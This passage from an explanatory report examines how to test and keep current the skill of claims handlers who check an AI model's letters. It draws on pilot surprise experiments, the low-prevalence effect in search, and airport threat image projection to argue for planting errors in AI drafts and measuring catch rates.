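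Deciding whether a letter is right is the handler's task, so a score for flagging letters may repeat about as well as d′ does. Certainty marks depend on insight into one's own judgment and may repeat less well. The findings above all come from one dataset about X's and O's, although a smaller study also found that M-Ratio repeated poorly. Low repeatability can also mean that people differ little, in which case certification could do little to distinguish them.

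There is little direct evidence on AI. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure reliance at a single moment, and few follow how it develops. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) did retest people, but it used a self-rating questionnaire and waited only one or two weeks.

### When the assistant changes

A user's skill can stay the same while the AI changes. The AI literacy test that Bogart and colleagues gave to Navy trainees included a question based on the idea that people can identify an AI by making ironic remarks, because humans understand irony better. The researchers dropped the question because AI models had become good at irony since 2022. Someone who had learned the "right" answer a few years earlier would still have got the mark, even though the method no longer worked.

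The same can happen to a handler who has learned how one assistant fails. Suppose the handler catches 90% of familiar kinds of mistake and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 80% of the assistant's mistakes are familiar, the handler catches 78% overall. If an update then fixes most of the old mistakes and introduces new ones, so that only 20% are familiar, the catch rate falls to 42%.

An update that only improves the assistant can also leave a handler too suspicious. Suppose a handler has a d′ of 1.68, and sending a wrong letter does 49 times as much harm as delaying a right one. When 10% of letters are wrong, a handler using the best threshold holds up 57% of the right letters. If an update cuts the error rate to 2%, the best threshold changes, and the handler should hold up only 20%. In every 1,000 letters, a handler who kept the old threshold would delay about 555 right ones instead of 196, and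 would catch about three more wrong ones.

The exam also goes out of date when the AI model changes. Peh and colleagues argue that changing the model amounts to changing the test form. Examiners then have to re-estimate each question's AI floor, retire questions that the new model can pass by itself, and reuse some questions from the old form to compare results. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether scores rose because candidates improved or because the assistant did.

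### Renewal rules for pilots, nurses and accountants

Established professions already deal with fading skills, in quite different ways:

| Profession | Periodic renewal | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| American private pilots | A review with an instructor every 24 months, on the ground and in the air | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days before carrying passengers |
| American registered nurses | Usually every two years, often with continuing education | Varies by state |
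| British nurses | Every three years, with 35 hours of continuing education | 450 hours of practice in those three years |
| American public accountants, including auditors | Typically 40 hours of continuing education a year | Rarely a fixed minimum |

Pilots have to show an instructor that they can still fly, while nurses and accountants mostly report training hours and don't normally resit the licensing exam. Hours are easy to count but weak evidence of competence, as the answer-sharing on audit firms' training tests suggests.

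These rules mainly address skills that fade while the job changes slowly. Aviation also has a rule for sudden change. An airline pilot who moves to a different type of jet must pass a practical test for that type, however recently they passed one for the old jet. An AI certificate needs a similar rule, because a vendor can replace the model at any time between scheduled renewals.

Retesting everyone after every update would take a lot of time. If the assistant changed four times a year and the exam took five hours, each handler would spend 20 hours a year on it. The insurer could instead test a sample of handlers on some letters from the new version. If 30 handlers each judged ten wrong letters and caught 80% of them, the margin of error on the group's rate would be about five points, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar. The result would show whether last year's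 certificates still meant much, but not which handlers had fallen behind.

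## Unannounced tests in simulators and at work

Every time the insurer retests its claims handlers, they will know that some of the letters in front of them are wrong. On an ordinary day most letters are right, and nobody warns the handlers about the wrong ones. Aviation has long tested people without such a warning, in flight simulators and at airport X-ray machines.

### Rehearsed emergencies that come as a surprise

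In 2013 the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published an experiment with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. In a simulator, the pilots faced three emergencies that airlines rehearse regularly: a stall, in which the wings lose lift, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies were presented as they are in training. But they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in a form they hadn't practised, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. A test using only the rehearsed versions would not have shown which pilots would struggle with the unfamiliar ones.

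Casner blamed drills in which people know what is coming and when. Geven added that such drills give no practice in recognising an emergency.

The second set of emergencies was both unexpected and unfamiliar, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team also didn't report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's team isolated surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same simulated stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and varying which came first. Before the surprise stall, the researchers told the pilots that the session had moved on to sensory illusions, and they asked a distracting question just as the stall began.

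| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough, without causing a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Pilots took 4.1 seconds to react when surprised and 2.0 seconds when warned, though part of the delay came from looking away to answer a question. All of them recovered safely. Landman's team hadn't trained them to full proficiency, and better-trained pilots might cope better with surprise.

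Six pilots completed as many steps when surprised as when warned, while five completed three fewer. Some of the six may have completed so few steps when warned that they had little room to do worse, but a pilot's warned result was clearly a poor guide to how much surprise would affect that pilot.

Landman's team distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. A wrong letter might surprise a handler but is unlikely to startle one. The pilots' self-rated anxiety didn't differ significantly between the two stalls, which suggests that being unprepared can hurt performance without panic.

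An earlier and larger experiment had similar results. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues told 45 airline pilots that they were on a familiarisation flight, then introduced a 74-knot tailwind that caused a stall. The researchers had briefed everyone on the recovery procedure. All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the procedure fully, and only 19 carried out its main step of holding the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot banked to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet. Lack of practice explains some of this, because many of the pilots also did badly on their first announced stall. The experiment did not include an announced version of the tailwind stall for comparison.

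In the simulator study closest to the claims handler's problem, instruments gave wrong information. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes an experiment with 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed readings. Test pilots are used to aircraft that behave unexpectedly, but they may also differ from airline pilots in other ways.

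These experiments are small and use different scenarios and scores. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judged that a formal meta-analysis of the area wasn't possible. So there is good reason to think that announced tests overstate people's ability, but no general figure for how much.

### People miss more of what they rarely see

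A second difficulty for a handler is that wrong letters are rare. People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

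Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. If claims handlers behaved the same way, a group that caught 88% of wrong letters in an exam would catch 70% at work.

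*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for American airport screeners, and for drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a much higher miss rate for screeners, 95%, from undercover tests. That figure doesn't show how much of the failure was due to rarity.

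Part of the low-prevalence effect may be reasonable, since the best threshold for reporting an error is higher when errors are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect as a shift in the threshold people use.

Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. The two explanations call for different remedies. An employer can move a threshold by explaining the consequences of missing an error, but that may not keep someone alert through the thirty-eighth letter of the day.

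The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, such as having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, also increased false alarms.

All of this research concerns finding things in pictures, and the size of the effect could be quite different for finding errors in letters, such as a mistaken reading of clause 7. But people searching pictures do best when their targets are common, as errors are in an exam where half the letters are wrong.

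### How often people say they check AI output

A handler can also miss an error by never looking for one. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), asking them to say in their own words whether they check what AI gives them. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

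Some said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time. Others checked at first but stopped when the answers kept turning out right, as one would expect if rare errors make people less watchful. About 11% mentioned checking when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That habit would not have stopped the burst-pipe letter, which looked like all the others.

These figures are a rough guide at best. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, ran the survey in May 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since then. People also tend to overstate their good habits, and the question covered any use of AI, including for fun. An insurer can get better information by using its own software to record whether a handler opened the policy before sending the letter. But a handler can open a policy without reading its last page, so the insurer would still need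 to know whether the handler catches mistakes.

### Planted weapons at airport X-ray machines

Airports test baggage screeners without warning during real work through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item. If the item was a planted image, the system notifies them and they inspect the bag again without it. If there was no planted image, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* explains that the system also notifies screeners when they miss a planted image.

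The system tests screeners and also compensates for the rarity of real bombs, because the planted images give screeners something to find and feedback on how they did. Airports typically plant images in 1% to 4% of bags.

A screener's score is usually just the hit rate. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff by their scores.

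In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured the reliability of the screeners' scores, which is the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between people. They cite a minimum reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for scores that have consequences for an individual.

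Reliability rose with the number of images, much as an exam's reliability rises with the number of tasks, so doubling a batch with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82. The table shows how many images the researchers found a screener needs. The last two columns assume that 2.9% of items contain a planted error, which was the airport's target, and that a claims handler reviews 40 letters a day.

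| Reliability | Planted images needed, on average | Range over eight half-years | Bags inspected | Working days for a claims handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 to 189 | 4,300 | 108 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 to 324 | 7,400 | 184 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 to 728 | 16,600 | 415 |

If letters measured handlers as reliably as bags measure screeners, the insurer would need most of a year to score one handler well enough to justify any consequences, and nearly two years to reach a reliability of 0.9. If the assistant changed every few months, the early results would be out of date before the score was ready. Handlers might differ more than screeners do, and then fewer letters would be enough.

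A team is much quicker to assess. Thirty handlers would together receive about 35 planted letters a day, so seven working days would be enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within roughly five percentage points.

### Do the scores predict anything?

Airports also run covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Buser's team compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. Screeners caught the item 79% of the time. Those whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly one and a half times the average screener's odds of catching it, or about an 85% chance.

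AI credentials lack this kind of evidence, which links a score to what people do when nobody has warned them. The researchers combined planted-image results from up to six months before and after each covert test, so they showed that the two measures are correlated, but not that one predicts later results on the other. Their data also came from one airport. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

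Screeners must also pass certification tests when they start work and regularly afterwards. CASRA, a Swiss research centre that has developed such tests, describes them as standardized and computer-based. A standardized test lets examiners compare screeners on the same terms, whereas threat image projection places random images in whatever bag comes along, so one screener may get easier items than another. Certification candidates know they are being tested, while screeners at a checkpoint have passengers waiting and don't know which bag will show a threat. Buser's team didn't compare planted-image scores with certification results, so their study can't show which better predicts performance on covert tests. At airports, screeners with low planted-image scores often have to retrain and pass certification again before returning to the X-ray machine.

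### What goes wrong with planted images

The most serious weakness is that screeners can raise their scores just by being more suspicious, as on any test that counts only hits. Buser's team had no usable false-alarm rates because the system recorded only total rejections, many of them for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid.

The scores also became less informative over the four years, because the average hit rate rose towards 90% and screeners differed less. By the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to reach a reliability of 0.8. The hit rate may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the images. A screener with an average workload would have seen about 2,800 planted images over the four years. These came from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with at least a tenth replaced every year, so many were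 probably repeats. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%.

In one study, screeners judged that about a third of planted images contained visible flaws or looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found flaws in about one image in six, with only a small effect on detection. But screeners at Buser's airport did better on planted images than on covert tests, so a 90% hit rate on planted images doesn't mean that a screener will stop 90% of real weapons.

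Immediate feedback can do harm too. Screeners who have only seen planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no planted image. A claims handler could make the same mistake by flagging the burst-pipe letter, reading "this was not a test", and sending it. The insurer would have to require a check of every flagged letter against the policy, just as airport staff search the bag.

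### Planting errors in an AI assistant's drafts

The insurer could build a similar system fairly easily. Software would take a correct draft, change one fact, place the draft in a handler's queue and record what the handler did. Peh and colleagues already insert errors into AI drafts this way in their exam. Similarly, companies that pay people to label data often hide items with known answers among the real ones, and software engineers sometimes add known bugs to code to see how many the reviewers find.

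The insurer would have one advantage over the airport. Someone has to check every flagged letter anyway, so the insurer can count false alarms and calculate each team's sensitivity as well as its hit rate.

Planted errors can also help estimate something an exam can't, which is how many real mistakes reach customers:

real errors in total ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose that in a month the handlers catch 160 of 200 planted errors, or 80%, along with 120 of the assistant's own mistakes. The assistant therefore made an estimated 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150 mistakes, and about 30 went out. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If handlers catch only 60% of the real ones, the assistant made 200, and 80 went out. Airport experience suggests that planted items tend to be easier to spot, so the insurer should treat 30 as a minimum. It could bring planted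 errors closer in difficulty to real ones by reusing the assistant's past mistakes with the names and dates changed.

### Harm, consent and who does the grading

One objection is that a planted error might reach a customer. With 30 handlers checking 40 letters a day each and 2.9% of the letters planted, handlers who catch 80% would try to send about seven planted letters a day, and the software would have to stop every one. If it failed once in a thousand times, one or two customers a year would get a false letter. But if 2% of the assistant's own letters are wrong, the same handlers already send more than 1,000 wrong letters a year. Raising their catch rate by one percentage point would prevent about 50 of those, so planting errors would probably prevent more wrong letters than it caused, even if it made handlers only slightly more alert.

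That calculation depends on a letter being easy to hold back. A false dose in a live patient's record is harder to contain, because another nurse or doctor might act on it before any software intervened. Hospitals would do better to plant complete cases that don't belong to any current patient.

Consent need not be a major obstacle, because employers can tell workers they will be tested without saying which cases are tests. The screeners at Buser's airport knew that planted images were used to monitor their performance, but not which bags would contain them. The insurer can likewise tell handlers that the queue includes test letters and how it will use the results. Some handlers will then be more careful, which makes the score slightly less representative of ordinary work but is good for customers.

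Surveillance is harder to justify. An exam takes a few hours, whereas planted errors produce a record of every working day, including days when someone was ill or short of sleep. An employer could easily start using that record to decide pay or dismissals long before it contained enough letters to be fair. Reporting results only for teams would avoid much of this, and the method measures teams best. But employers could not then use the results to identify people who should not work alone, which is one of the main things they want from a certificate.

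Employers would also be grading their own staff. An insurer that wants to assure a regulator that people are overseeing its AI has a reason to plant easy errors, and a 95% catch rate would look excellent to anyone who hadn't seen the letters, even if the errors were absurd. A handler's score also wouldn't carry over to a new job, because another insurer wouldn't know how hard the test had been. An independent exam avoids both problems.

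An outside auditor could instead run covert tests like those at airports. The auditor would invent customers, set up policies with extensions on the last page, submit claims and check the letters that came back. No real customer would be at risk, and the insurer wouldn't choose the cases. The test would cover the assistant and the handler together, so a wrong refusal would mean that both had failed, but a correct letter might mean only that the assistant was right.
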